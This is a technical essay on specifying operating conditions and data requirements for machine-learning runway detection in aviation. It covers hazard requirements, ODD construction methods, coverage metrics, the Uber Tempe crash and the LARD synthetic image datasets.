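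Their hazard assessment starts with two catastrophic failures of the whole system: it stops steering, or it steers incorrectly. It stops steering when data from all three subsystems is lost, and steers incorrectly when the combined data is misleading. For the network, the authors list wrong answers on slightly distorted images, and inputs unlike the training data, for example after a change of sensor. When an input is unlike the training data, the filter rejects the image and the network produces no output. Filtering thus replaces a possibly misleading value with a missing one, which is safer only while the other cameras still provide good data. The authors say their list of failures is not exhaustive.

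They then write four requirements.

| Applies to | Requirement, in short | What a tester would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Perception subsystem | Compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing | The permitted error and failure rate, and any requirement for d |
| Network | Compute the same angle when it receives a filtered image | What the subsystem should output when the filter rejects an image |
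| Training data | Include altered images that exercise all known variations that can affect the output | Which variations, over what range and in how many images |
| Flight management system | Announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles | How large a difference counts, how long a cycle lasts and what the aircraft does next |

The first requirement is far from usable. A network whose angle was off by 20 degrees would arguably satisfy it, since it would still have computed an angle. The requirement also covers the approach, although the system is for use after touchdown and the images come from an aircraft moving along the runway.

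The fourth comes closest to dealing with the absence of a valid answer, but it doesn't cover the case where two networks agree on the same wrong value, which is quite possible if they learned from the same images. The three inputs then don't all disagree, so the system need not announce anything. Even if it does announce a failure, that doesn't keep the aircraft on the runway when no human is on board.

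These requirements are research examples, and the report is not FAA policy, but the missing numbers reflect an unsolved problem. Paul and colleagues list as an open question how to quantify a model's failure probability, as engineers do for ordinary sensors, in order to write suitable requirements.

The data come from a public Stanford collection made in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The images show one runway at Grant County International Airport, seen from a simulated camera on the right wing. There are no images from the proposed system's other two cameras, on the nose and left wing. The developers cropped each image and reduced it to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values. They trained one network for each of four conditions and a fifth on all of them, using 179,327 training images in total and 26,396 test images.

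The table shows the loss for three of the five networks. Loss here combines the squared errors in d and θ, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.27 | 3.91 | 3.27 | 68.9 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.73 | 15.7 |

A developer could truthfully report a loss of 3.27 for the afternoon network, which does about as well under overcast skies. At night, its loss is 21 times as high. Pooling all four test sets gives a loss of about 20, which doesn't reflect performance by day or at night. An accuracy figure is therefore close to meaningless without the conditions in which it was measured. If a requirement sets only an overall figure, whether the network passes depends on the mix of test images.

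Training on all conditions helps a lot, but the night loss is still four to six times the daytime values. The presence of day images in training can't fully explain this gap, because the network trained only on night images did even worse at night.

These results don't show whether a loss of 15.7 is good enough, because the requirements set no tolerance and the loss combines position and heading errors, which matter in different ways. If the calculation used metres and degrees, 15.7 could mean a typical error of about 4 metres in position with a perfect heading, or about 4 degrees in heading with a perfect position. A usable requirement would limit each error separately, by day and by night. Even then, the results would apply only to one simulated runway, because the training and test images show the same one.

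### The trouble with "all known" variations

Of the four requirements, only the one on training data deals with the variety of conditions. It calls for data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of images, such as darker or tilted ones. These copies must cover "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions. "Non-adversarial" excludes changes designed to fool the network.

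This requirement applies only to variations that someone has listed, so a team that lists fewer can meet it more easily. If the team lists only brightness, tilt and blur, nothing prompts a tester to look for reflections on a wet runway. A list of operating conditions that omits snow has the same weakness. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the requirement's quality.

The definition of foreseeable operating conditions also contains the word "known", which Holloway warns could be read too narrowly or too broadly. Developers might dismiss conditions as too improbable, or a regulator might demand that they account for every condition anyone could imagine. He thinks underestimating the range of conditions is the greater danger. A requirement on data should specify whose knowledge counts, since pilots know of conditions that the machine-learning team may have forgotten.

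Training on a listed condition doesn't guarantee good performance in it. GE's list included night, and a quarter of the training images showed night scenes, yet the network still did much worse at night. A stronger requirement would refer to a named, version-controlled list of variations, with a range for each, reviewed by experts from outside the development team. A second requirement would set the permitted error and failure rate for each variation. A tester could then check both requirements against the list, but could not check whether the list is complete.

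## How can an applicant list the foreseeable operating conditions?

An applicant can work from the top down, by deriving the conditions from what people will use the system for, or from the bottom up, by recording real operations and describing what the recordings contain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), says it is unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD that comes from data alone. The paper assumes EASA would not, and works from the top down.

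### From the intended use to a list of parameters

The applicant first writes a concept of operations, which describes in plain language who will use the system, what they will use it for, and how they will share the work with it. The DLR team describes the present system, justifies the change, describes the new system, divides the tasks between people and software, and then writes operational scenarios. Some scenarios must take the system outside its operating conditions, so that everyone involved can see what happens then.

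An applicant can work out much of the weather to list from the concept of operations. A landing aid for private pilots on clear days can exclude snow. But Paul and colleagues suggest that autonomous landing may be needed as a backup for pilots who become incapacitated, as those on Helios Airways Flight 522 did in 2005, and such a backup has to land in whatever weather it meets. Their summary of the concept of operations consists of three statements, about a camera, a model and a flight management system. It mentions no weather, time of day or type of runway, so a reader could list few operating conditions from it.

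In the second step, the team derives the operational domain from the scenarios. The DLR framework uses the headings of ISO 34503 (scenery, environment and dynamic elements) and its table format, in which each row gives an attribute, its values, and whether the domain includes or excludes them. To find the attributes, the team goes through each scenario layer by layer, then consults the standards for that type of equipment, and finally asks experts. If an expert adds a condition, the team also has to correct the scenarios.

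In this format, a team that leaves an attribute out of the table in effect assumes that the attribute doesn't affect the system. The framework requires the team to validate such assumptions, but the team can hardly validate one it doesn't know it has made.

Third, the team breaks the system's function into smaller ones and marks those that the learned component performs. For each row of the operational domain, it checks whether the condition matters to that component. DLR's worked example is a collision-avoidance system in which one network recommends climbing or descending and another recommends turning. The first network needs the difference in height between the two aircraft, but not its own aircraft's map position or absolute altitude. The team can work out the range of that difference from other rows. Two aircraft that can each climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute can close a gap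 of 10,000 feet within the network's 60-second time horizon, so the limit is 10,000 feet above or below.

Finally, the team adds conditions that exist only for the component. DLR recommends following the signal to the sensor and listing everything that affects it on the way. For a runway camera, the team would follow the light from the sun through cloud and haze to the tarmac, then through rain, windscreen and lens to the sensor. They would probably think of a wet windscreen, which a description of the whole aircraft could easily omit.

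The resulting ODD for the turning network has 16 attributes, while the research project MLEAP had listed six for the same kind of system. One of the attributes missing from MLEAP's list was the type of the other aircraft, so a dataset built to that list could include helicopters, which DLR's list excludes.

A longer list isn't necessarily more realistic, though. The DLR analysts identified the pilot's reaction time and GPS position errors as relevant, then set both to zero. They followed earlier research for the reaction time, and set the GPS error to zero because large errors are uncommon. Since every human pilot needs some time to react, this ODD strictly excludes all human pilots.

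### A table for the runway camera

The table below applies the format to the runway detector. The limits on distance, angles, sun, visibility and surface follow the system described by Balduzzi and colleagues. The other entries are illustrative.

| Heading | Parameter | Included | Excluded | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Runway surface | Hard, markings visible | Grass; markings under snow or water | Recent weather |
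| Scenery | View of the runway | Whole runway in view | Partly hidden by terrain or buildings | Position, camera angle |
| Environment | Visibility | Over 4 km | 4 km or less | Rain, haze |
| Environment | Sun height | More than 5° above the horizon | Lower sun, night | Date, time, latitude |
| Environment | Sun direction relative to the camera | All directions | None | Time, runway heading |
| Environment | Rain and snowfall | None to moderate rain | Heavy rain, any snowfall | Temperature |
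| Dynamic elements | Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | Anything else | None |
| Dynamic elements | Vertical angle | 2.5° to 8° | Anything else | None |
| Dynamic elements | Angle to the centreline | Less than 5° to either side | Anything else | None |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic on the runway | None | Any aircraft or vehicle | None |
| Component | Windscreen | Clean or lightly wet | Ice, cracks, heavy streaks | Rain, temperature |
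| Component | Camera | Approved type and mounting, no faults | Anything else | None |

The last two rows come under a fourth heading, which DLR adds for conditions arising from the rest of the system. Faults belong there because the developer must decide whether the component should keep working despite a fault such as a failing sensor.

DLR adds two more columns, one for the sensor that measures each parameter and one for its expected distribution. The sensor column will have gaps, because an aircraft may have no instrument that measures, for example, streaks on the windscreen. Someone has to note these when collecting the images. DLR's own distribution column is empty except for constants, because the team expects to fill in the rest once the data exist. However, if the distributions come from the dataset, the dataset will match them perfectly whether or not it is representative. The distributions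 need to come from another source, such as flight logs and airport weather records.

The column on dependencies is an addition to DLR's format, which cannot show that one parameter's range depends on another. Suppose the table listed the aircraft's height instead of its vertical angle. The heights would run from about 80 feet (2.5° at 0.3 nautical miles) to about 1,700 feet (8° at 2 nautical miles). Read separately, the ranges for distance and height would allow an aircraft to be at 1,700 feet when it is 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, which is a vertical angle of 43°. Nearly 60% of the permitted combinations of distance and height would break the limits on the angle.

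Using the angle as the parameter removes that problem, but rain and visibility have no similar substitute, so the applicant needs rules for them as well as ranges. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral proposal by Rabe, treats the ODD as a set of scenarios. It uses logical constraints to remove implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a two-lane highway, and links the rest to the data points that show them.

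That example shows how such rules can go wrong, since a car can end up sideways on a highway after a skid. It is safer to remove only what geometry or physics makes impossible. If a rule also removes what is merely unusual or forbidden, the list loses its difficult cases and the applicant has no reason to collect images of them.

### What kind of data point is it?

Once a list has ranges, engineers can classify any data point by where it lies relative to them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines classes intended for the joint industry standard. Its example is a learned component for take-off whose ODD has only two parameters, altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The component's ODD runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet, and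 up to Mach 0.4. The ODD of the model inside the component starts at 0 feet because data from below sea level are scarce. The examples below use the model's ODD.

| Class | Where the point lies | Take-off | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | 1 nautical mile away, sun 40° up |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | 2 nautical miles away, everything else mid-range |
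| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet | 2 nautical miles away with the sun at its lowest |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can't reasonably occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways | Sun directly overhead at the northernmost airport |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.5 at 5,000 feet | 3 nautical miles away |
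| Inlier | Outside the ODD, but moved inside by a data error | 20,000 feet stored as 2,000 | 5,500 metres stored as 5,500 feet |
| Novelty | Inside every listed range, but outside the ODD if a missing parameter were added | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in warmer air than in the training data | Runway half resurfaced in much darker tarmac |

Kaakai and colleagues define edge cases as values at the limit of a range, while EASA defines them as rare values. This difference matters for sun direction. If the range runs from −180° to 180°, the sun shines straight into the camera at 0°, in the middle. A team that tested only the limits would photograph the runway with the sun behind the aircraft and miss the glare. An applicant should therefore state which definition it uses, and preferably test both kinds of edge case.

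An outlier sometimes shows that the list is wrong. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4. Either the designers meant to exclude such aircraft, or they missed a requirement and the limit should be Mach 0.5. Because the aircraft measures its own speed, the mistake would become apparent soon after cargo flights began.

Novelties, such as the half-resurfaced runway, are harder to spot. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in operation may not detect them, because if it could, the relevant feature would already be on the list. This goes slightly too far, since software might reject an image as unusual even if nobody had named the unusual feature. But their advice to put the effort into identifying parameters during development is sound. They expect the remaining omissions to be found in testing, in reviews of the ODD or in service.

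### Who has to agree on the list

Paul and colleagues at GE say a "hierarchy of stakeholders" should together specify, audit and agree on the conditions "at different levels of granularity". These stakeholders include the customer, the developer's internal stakeholders, the safety, system and AI engineers, and representatives of the regulator. The researchers don't divide the work among these groups or explain who decides when the groups disagree.

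The list needs different levels because people can interpret the same words differently. If an airline asks for "winter operations", a pilot may think of a slippery runway and a crosswind, but an AI engineer should think of snow that hides the markings, a sun that stays low even at noon, and a bright landscape that makes the camera darken the whole picture. If the airline and the engineer sign a document that lists only "winter operations", they have agreed on very little. The engineer's version has to name each of these conditions and link it to the airline's entry, so that a pilot can check the list and notice omissions, such as de-icing fluid on the windscreen.

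For a runway camera, the customer could list the airports, seasons and times of day, while pilots and airport staff describe the conditions they have seen there. The safety engineers could identify the conditions in which a wrong box would be dangerous, and the AI engineers could identify those that change the image. The regulator's representatives would then audit the result. This division is only a suggestion, but some such plan is necessary because each group may otherwise assume that another has covered a condition such as snow.

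A list that everyone has signed may still be incomplete. Paul and colleagues expect the foreseeable operating conditions of a neural network to be "unbounded" for most practical purposes. Agreement can show that people with the relevant knowledge looked for omissions and had the chance to object. It also helps later, when someone asks why a condition was left out.

### Building the domain from recorded data

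Experts can usually name a parameter and its range, but they struggle to describe how parameters depend on one another, particularly when weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore calculate the ODD from recordings.

They treat each recorded moment as a point whose coordinates are its parameter values, such as distance and sun height. After merging points that are too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish, they place a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each remaining point. At a condition x, the height of the bump around recorded point i is

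αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²),

where k runs over the parameters and wᵢₖ is the width of the bump along parameter k. The bump has height 1 at the recorded point itself and falls towards 0 further away. The method then combines all the bumps into a single value, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold, say 0.8. A condition one width away from a single recorded point has an affinity of 0.61, so it is outside. A condition halfway between two recorded points, one width from each, has an affinity of 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85, so it is inside. The ODD therefore includes small gaps between recorded points but doesn't extend far beyond them.

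The spacing of the data determines the widths of the bumps. The widest extend over the median distance between neighbouring points multiplied by √(ln N), where N is the number of points, and isolated points get narrower bumps. To set the threshold, the team holds back some of the recorded points and chooses a value that wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of them, such as 10%. If some conditions are known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the bumps around them until the affinity there is low enough.

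A simpler method would be to use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. But the hull also includes any hole in the data. In one test on the collision-avoidance network that recommends climbing or descending, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the ODD. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points in that region. The kernel method included 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was also given other points from the region as examples to exclude.

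They also compared the result with an ODD they already knew, using 622,110 recorded states for the climbing network and 385,925 for the turning network. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were in the known ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of the recorded states, the method accepted only 59% of the test points in the climbing network's ODD and 46% of those in the turning network's. The recordings did not include states from large parts of either domain. The figures for the whole domain are probably lower still, because the team placed half of the test points near recorded states.

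The agreed 10% therefore applies only to conditions like those in the recordings. An airline that recorded a year of approaches in southern Spain might get an ODD that excludes snow on the runway, even if it also flew to Oslo. This error is at least cautious, because the airline would find that its Oslo flights were outside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues point out that the ODD can also be too broad. If pilots sometimes landed in worse visibility than was safe, the data would contain those landings and the method would include them in the ODD, because it cannot determine whether recorded conditions were acceptable. Christensen and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

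The method is also limited to parameters that someone has recorded as numbers, and more flights would not change that. If nobody logged the state of the runway surface, an approach to a snow-covered runway and one to a dry runway can be the same point. A person looking through the pictures would see the snow, which is why the DLR framework recommends searching existing datasets for new attributes. The usefulness of that search depends on the dataset, and the one available for the climbing network contained only four attributes, all of which the team already had.

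### Checking the list against operation

Applicants can also use recordings to test a list that experts have written. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) presents a way to do this for road vehicles, where the list is a catalogue of scenario categories, such as another car cutting in. Type I coverage measures whether the recorded scenarios reach all relevant parts of the ODD. Type II coverage measures whether the catalogue accounts for everything relevant in the recordings, so it can reveal missing categories.

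The simplest Type II measure is the share of recorded moments to which at least one scenario category applies. The team tried it on HighD, a dataset of cars and trucks that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the automated one and searched its surroundings for ten scenario categories.

The ten categories covered about 75% of the moments. In the rest, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything listed in the catalogue. Adding one category, for a vehicle with nothing in front of it, raised the coverage to 100%. The test had found a gap in the catalogue, although it was for a low-risk situation.

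A bad catalogue can also score 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the two categories "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would be enough. They therefore also check whether each nearby vehicle plays a main part in some scenario. The ten categories covered every vehicle within 10 metres directly ahead in the same lane, but missed some of those further ahead and many in other lanes. A vehicle two lanes away had no main part in any category. This test is more demanding, but the score can still be inflated if the software detects scenarios that never happened.

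Neither measure can detect conditions missing from the recordings. HighD tracks only cars and trucks, so a catalogue could cover it perfectly without including pedestrians. De Gelder and colleagues leave to future research how to measure whether an ODD covers the conditions a vehicle will meet.

*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the training data of a driving system. It describes about 250,000 moments of driving in Boston and Singapore with nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection, and labels a moment "unknown" if none applies. One pattern covers approaching a pedestrian crossing, but none covers a person crossing anywhere else. If someone steps into a straight road between crossings, the moment still matches "ego vehicle driving on straight road" (the ego vehicle is the automated one), so it isn't labelled unknown.

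An applicant could adapt the check to runways by asking people who did not write the list to label recorded approaches with it. The labellers would need a "none of these" option under each heading. If the list offered only "dry" and "wet" for the runway surface, they would choose that option for the first snowy approach, which would reveal the gap. They would also need a free-text box for anything else they saw, in case the list had no heading for the surface.

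### The pedestrian in Tempe

A case much like the one missing from those nine patterns had already occurred. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

Uber had limited its tests in the area to mapped routes on urban and rural roads other than highways, at speeds of up to 45 mph. It allowed driving at night, but not in heavy rain or snow or on roads with accumulated snow. Before the crash, the car was following its mapped route at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. It was within all of these limits, but none of them concerned what pedestrians might do.

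Fortune (2019) quoted an investigation document as stating that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." According to the final report, which is more precise, the software predicted where a road user would go partly from a goal typical of that kind of road user, such as staying in a lane. The software assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted the crossing from the woman's movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

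The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded its record of her movement with each change. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It detected that she was fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do in case of a false alarm.

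The omission was one of several failures. Adding "pedestrians may cross anywhere" to a list would not have stopped the software from discarding its record of the pedestrian's movement, although tests written for that entry might well have revealed the fault. The human operator, who was on board to intervene, was streaming a television show on a phone.

It was foreseeable that people would cross there. The central reservation had brick paving that looked like a footpath, and four signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. In a count three months later, 66 pedestrians used that stretch of road in one day, though a nearby event probably raised the number. Watching the road for an hour might have been more useful than Uber's mapping of the route, which used cameras and lasers to record fixed surroundings such as kerbs and signs, but not how people behaved there.

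### Which omissions each method can find

The methods fail in different places, so an applicant has good reason to use more than one.

| What is missing | Top-down review | ODD built from recordings | List checked against recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a range, such as cargo aircraft above Mach 0.4 | Found if a reviewer knows the fleet | Found if the recordings include it | Found if the recordings include it |
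| A dependency, such as that between rain and visibility | Found if it is simple | Found where data are dense | Missed if the check treats each parameter separately |
| A parameter, such as snow on the runway | Found if the right expert takes part | Missed unless someone logged it | Found if labellers see it and can report it |
| Forbidden or unusual behaviour, such as crossing between crosswalks | Easily dismissed as implausible | Missed unless someone logged it | Missed if a broad category absorbs it |
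| A condition that nobody involved has thought of or recorded | Missed | Missed | Missed |

It is better for the experts to write the list from the intended use before they see the recordings, because otherwise they may list only what they have just watched. Other people can then test the list on recordings from as many airports and seasons as possible. The applicant should record every condition this adds. If the tenth airport still adds as many as the second did, the list is unfinished. If the additions stop, that is encouraging only to the extent that the later airports differed from the earlier ones. For example, recordings from ten airports in southern Spain might not reveal that snow is missing from the list.

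## How are operating conditions turned into requirements on images?

A list of operating conditions describes the aircraft's surroundings, such as the distance to the runway, the height of the sun and the weather, but the test dataset consists of images. To check the images against the list, engineers must first work out how each condition changes an image, and some conditions have no visible effect.

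### From the landing cone to the picture

Cappi and colleagues worked through this step for the runway detector, using the public LARD dataset. They start with the rule that the whole landing system must permit a landing as long as the aircraft is in the "generic landing approach cone". Three parameters of the cone describe the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, a spot on the centreline 300 metres beyond the threshold (the start of the runway). Three more describe the aircraft's attitude, meaning how it is tilted and turned. The table also gives the ranges that replaced the original ones in 2026.

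| Parameter | Original range | Range in *LARD 2.0* | Main effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the threshold | Size of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° | How flattened the runway looks |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° to either side | Up to 3° to either side | How much the runway slants |
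| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up | How high the runway sits |
| Yaw, relative to the runway's heading | Up to 10° | Up to 24°; 18.5° in the last 2,500 m | How far left or right the runway sits |
| Roll | Up to 10° | Up to 30° beyond 4,500 m; 15° down to 2,500 m; then 10° | Rotation of the whole scene |

Geometry links these parameters to the image. One matrix converts the positions of the runway's corners into coordinates centred on the camera, and a second converts those into pixels. For example, if the nose points 8° down and the aiming point lies 2.2° below the horizon, the aiming point appears 5.8° above the middle of the image. If the nose is level and the aiming point lies 3.8° below the horizon, it appears 3.8° below the middle. In an image that is 1,024 pixels high and covers 60° vertically, the aiming point therefore stays within a band about 150 pixels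 tall, as long as the wings are level and the runway is straight ahead. A program can check whether the aiming point falls within this range of rows, which it could not do with a pitch angle alone.

The six parameters don't cover the weather, the light or the look of the airport. Without more detail, Cappi and colleagues could only define the ODD at image level as the infinite set of all pictures a camera could take during a landing, which they call "unexploitable". They then added lists of visual features, compiled with experts, and four data quality requirements.

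| Requirement | What it asks for | What the team examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Generated images that compare well with real camera images | Nothing yet | Left for future work |
| Completeness | Images that cover the operating conditions and scenarios | Plots of aircraft positions, a map of airports | Positions span the cone |
| Representativeness | The right distribution for each image-level parameter | Training images against test images | Similar, with few large runways |
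| Accuracy | Precise, unambiguous labels | The labelling method | Software calculates the corners from known coordinates |

None of the four has a threshold, so a dataset cannot clearly pass or fail.

### One requirement, from the aircraft to the dataset

The landing system has to work at distances from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08. Distance mainly changes the size of the runway in the image, so this range becomes a requirement on the size of the boxes around the runways. The dataset should contain boxes of every size that the cone can produce, in the proportions specified for operation.

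To check this, the team measured the area of each labelled box and compared the training images with the test images. The version that Ducoffe and colleagues described in 2023 had 14,433 training images of 32 runways and 2,221 synthetic test images of 79 runways at other airports. The distributions of box sizes were similar in the two sets. The vast majority of boxes were larger than 25 by 25 pixels, which is enough for a person to spot the runway. But few boxes were large, and the team warned that this might bias the model when the aircraft is close.

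The check found a gap at the near end of the range, but nobody had specified how many large boxes the dataset needed, so it was unclear whether the gap was acceptable. The comparison also lacked an independent reference. Cappi and colleagues compare the training images with test images that they assume faithfully represent the ODD. Since nearly all the images came from the same generator, the two sets would resemble each other even if both were unlike real approaches.

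The 25-pixel figure is also a poor guide because it refers to the original pictures, which are 2,448 pixels wide. Many detectors shrink a picture before analysing it, and at a width of 640 pixels, a 25-pixel runway is 6 or 7 pixels across. *YOLO-RWY* (2024) describes a detector of the same name trained on LARD. On real footage in ordinary conditions, its average precision (the same as mean average precision when there is only one type of object) rose from 0.611 with 640-pixel pictures to 0.744 with 1,280-pixel pictures, without retraining. A requirement on runway size should therefore apply to the picture the model receives.

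Engineers can also get requirements wrong by deriving them from the images instead of the cone. Cappi and colleagues report that most boxes are between 0.5 and 1.5 times as tall as they are wide, and take this as a sign that the images suit a detector. A requirement that every box fall in this range would reject some ordinary approaches. For example, when an aircraft is exactly on the centreline of a runway 3,000 metres long and 45 metres wide, on a 3° descent and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, the box around the runway is more than twice as tall as it is wide.

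### What the translation loses

An image alone is not enough to determine the distance to a runway, because a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres away looks as wide as one 60 metres wide and 4 kilometres away. LARD's generated images come with the exact distance, but its real images are frames from YouTube landing videos, with no record of the aircraft's position. For these, LARD uses the time left until landing instead, assuming that aircraft land at similar speeds.

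Ducoffe and colleagues had 103 real images in 2023 and have since increased the number to more than 1,800. They wrote in 2023 that the real images lie inside the cone "by definition", because they were filmed from commercial aircraft. That is probably true of most of them, but a crew can fly an unusual approach, and nobody could tell from these records which images show one.

Weather is harder to translate. In an example from Cappi and colleagues, the system has to work from −5°C to 40°C, in mist or on a perfectly sunny day, and the engineers express these conditions as ranges of contrast and brightness. Cappi and colleagues say that each such translation needs a rationale. For mist, a range of contrast is not enough, because mist fades distant objects more than near ones, whereas lowering a photograph's contrast fades everything equally. A dataset of photographs with lowered contrast could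 cover the whole range without including any mist.

Other visible properties of the image, such as the colour of the grass and the runway's position in the frame, have no corresponding ODD parameter. In LARD's real footage, the runway tends to be towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit.

The lists of visual features record how much each feature should matter. A runway's outline and main markings are essential. Tyre marks or a control tower may support a detection, but the model should also work without them. The colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference, and cars or a central barrier should rule out a detection, since they indicate a motorway. The lists vary with distance, because markings are invisible from far away. If tests show that a model relies on field colour, Cappi and colleagues would change the training data or retrain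 the model. Until the model stops relying on it, field colour is in effect an unlisted operating parameter.

In one case, the images determined the operating conditions. Google Earth Studio, which rendered the images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team restricted the landing system to clear daylight. This does little harm in a research dataset, but an applicant who did the same would be limiting when an aircraft may land because of a shortcoming in a graphics tool. The team later added Microsoft Flight Simulator as a source of images, which made the restriction unnecessary.

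### What LARD 2.0 corrected

By 2026, use of the dataset had shown that the original cone led to unrealistic landing scenarios, according to *LARD 2.0*. The paper also reports that the dataset covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

The original range for distance included positions 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from the aiming point. The aiming point is 300 metres beyond the threshold, so an aircraft that close is already over the runway. Two of the runway's four corners are then behind the camera, which contradicts the condition that the whole runway be in view. The new range stops 280 metres before the threshold. The original range for pitch allowed no nose-up attitude, though airliners commonly fly the approach with the nose slightly up. The new range includes this. The limits on yaw and roll now also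 depend on distance, so the ODD no longer treats a 30° bank 5 kilometres out the same as one just before landing.

Only the lateral angle, out of five, has a narrower range throughout, although the revision is described as "tightening" the cone. The change in ranges matters because the team drew the aircraft's positions and attitudes for the new dataset evenly from the whole of each range, whereas the original generator clustered them around the middle. If the draws are independent, only about 6% of the new combinations would have been inside the old cone. The band of rows in which the aiming point can appear grows from about 150 pixels to nearly 370, so a dataset that filled the old band would leave more than half of the new one empty.

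Uniform sampling helps show how a model performs near the limits of its operating conditions. But it also makes steep banks and large yaw angles far more common than on real approaches, so the dataset covers more conditions without becoming more representative. The new generator also accepts recorded flight paths, which an applicant could use to build a test dataset with conditions in realistic proportions.

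The team started with the 300 busiest airports and kept 260, with about 980 runways, after dropping those with poor satellite pictures. For each runway, it planned 30 images from each of five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The plan called for almost 150,000 images, and about 110,000 remained after quality control. Some images were rightly discarded because they placed the aircraft inside a hillside. Dropping whole airports for poor pictures is riskier, because those airports may differ from the rest, for example by being in cloudier regions.

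The runway positions in the five sources also differ by a few metres. An error of 5 metres spans less than a pixel in an image taken from 6,000 metres away, but about 16 pixels from 280 metres. The team therefore measured the corners separately in each source, using a small detector trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures of threshold markings.

In the benchmark, a detector trained only on runways whose cone contained the aircraft scored 0.967 when a predicted box had to overlap the label by at least 50% to count as correct, and 0.812 when it had to overlap by at least 75%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Finding the runway was thus easier than fitting a tight box around it. The detector also found more than half of the runways labelled as having the aircraft just outside their cone, although it had no training labels for them. A range in the ODD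 determines which images a team collects and labels, but a model can still work outside that range.

### Can synthetic images fill the gaps?

To make the original LARD images, engineers entered the coordinates of each runway's corners once. Software then placed a virtual camera at many points in the cone, Google Earth Studio rendered each view, and the two matrices gave the corners' positions in each image, so one annotation can label any number of images. The images are based on real satellite photographs, but Google does not disclose how the tool combines and adapts these, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that this may introduce biases.

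A detector can depend heavily on the look of one source. *LARD 2.0* trained eleven detectors on different selections of the five sources. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the others, while the one trained on all five sources had the best average. This is a good reason to mix sources, but it is weak evidence about real cameras because all the test pictures in this comparison were also synthetic.

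The detector in *YOLO-RWY* gives a better idea of how much performance drops from synthetic images to real footage. It was trained only on LARD's synthetic images. Its average precision was 0.760 on synthetic test images, 0.611 on real footage in ordinary conditions, and 0.413 on real footage in difficult conditions such as snow, fog or backlight. The real footage also came from different cameras and included harder scenes, so the drop may not be due entirely to the simulator.

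The synthetic images were a poor guide to which detector was better. The researchers' changes to a standard detector raised its score by just 0.006 on synthetic images but by 0.065 on difficult real footage. They also compared three ways of combining image features of different sizes. A team with only synthetic test images would have chosen the one with the best synthetic score, but it did worse than the standard detector on all the real footage.

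Training is different, as Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found for night landings in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*. For training, they had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports but no real night images, so they generated 5,000 day and 5,000 night images of 199 airports in a flight simulator. They tested the detectors on 200 real day and 200 real night images from eight airports that were not in any training set. The table shows the average precision.

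| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 0.586 | 0.152 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| Both | 0.668 | 0.434 |

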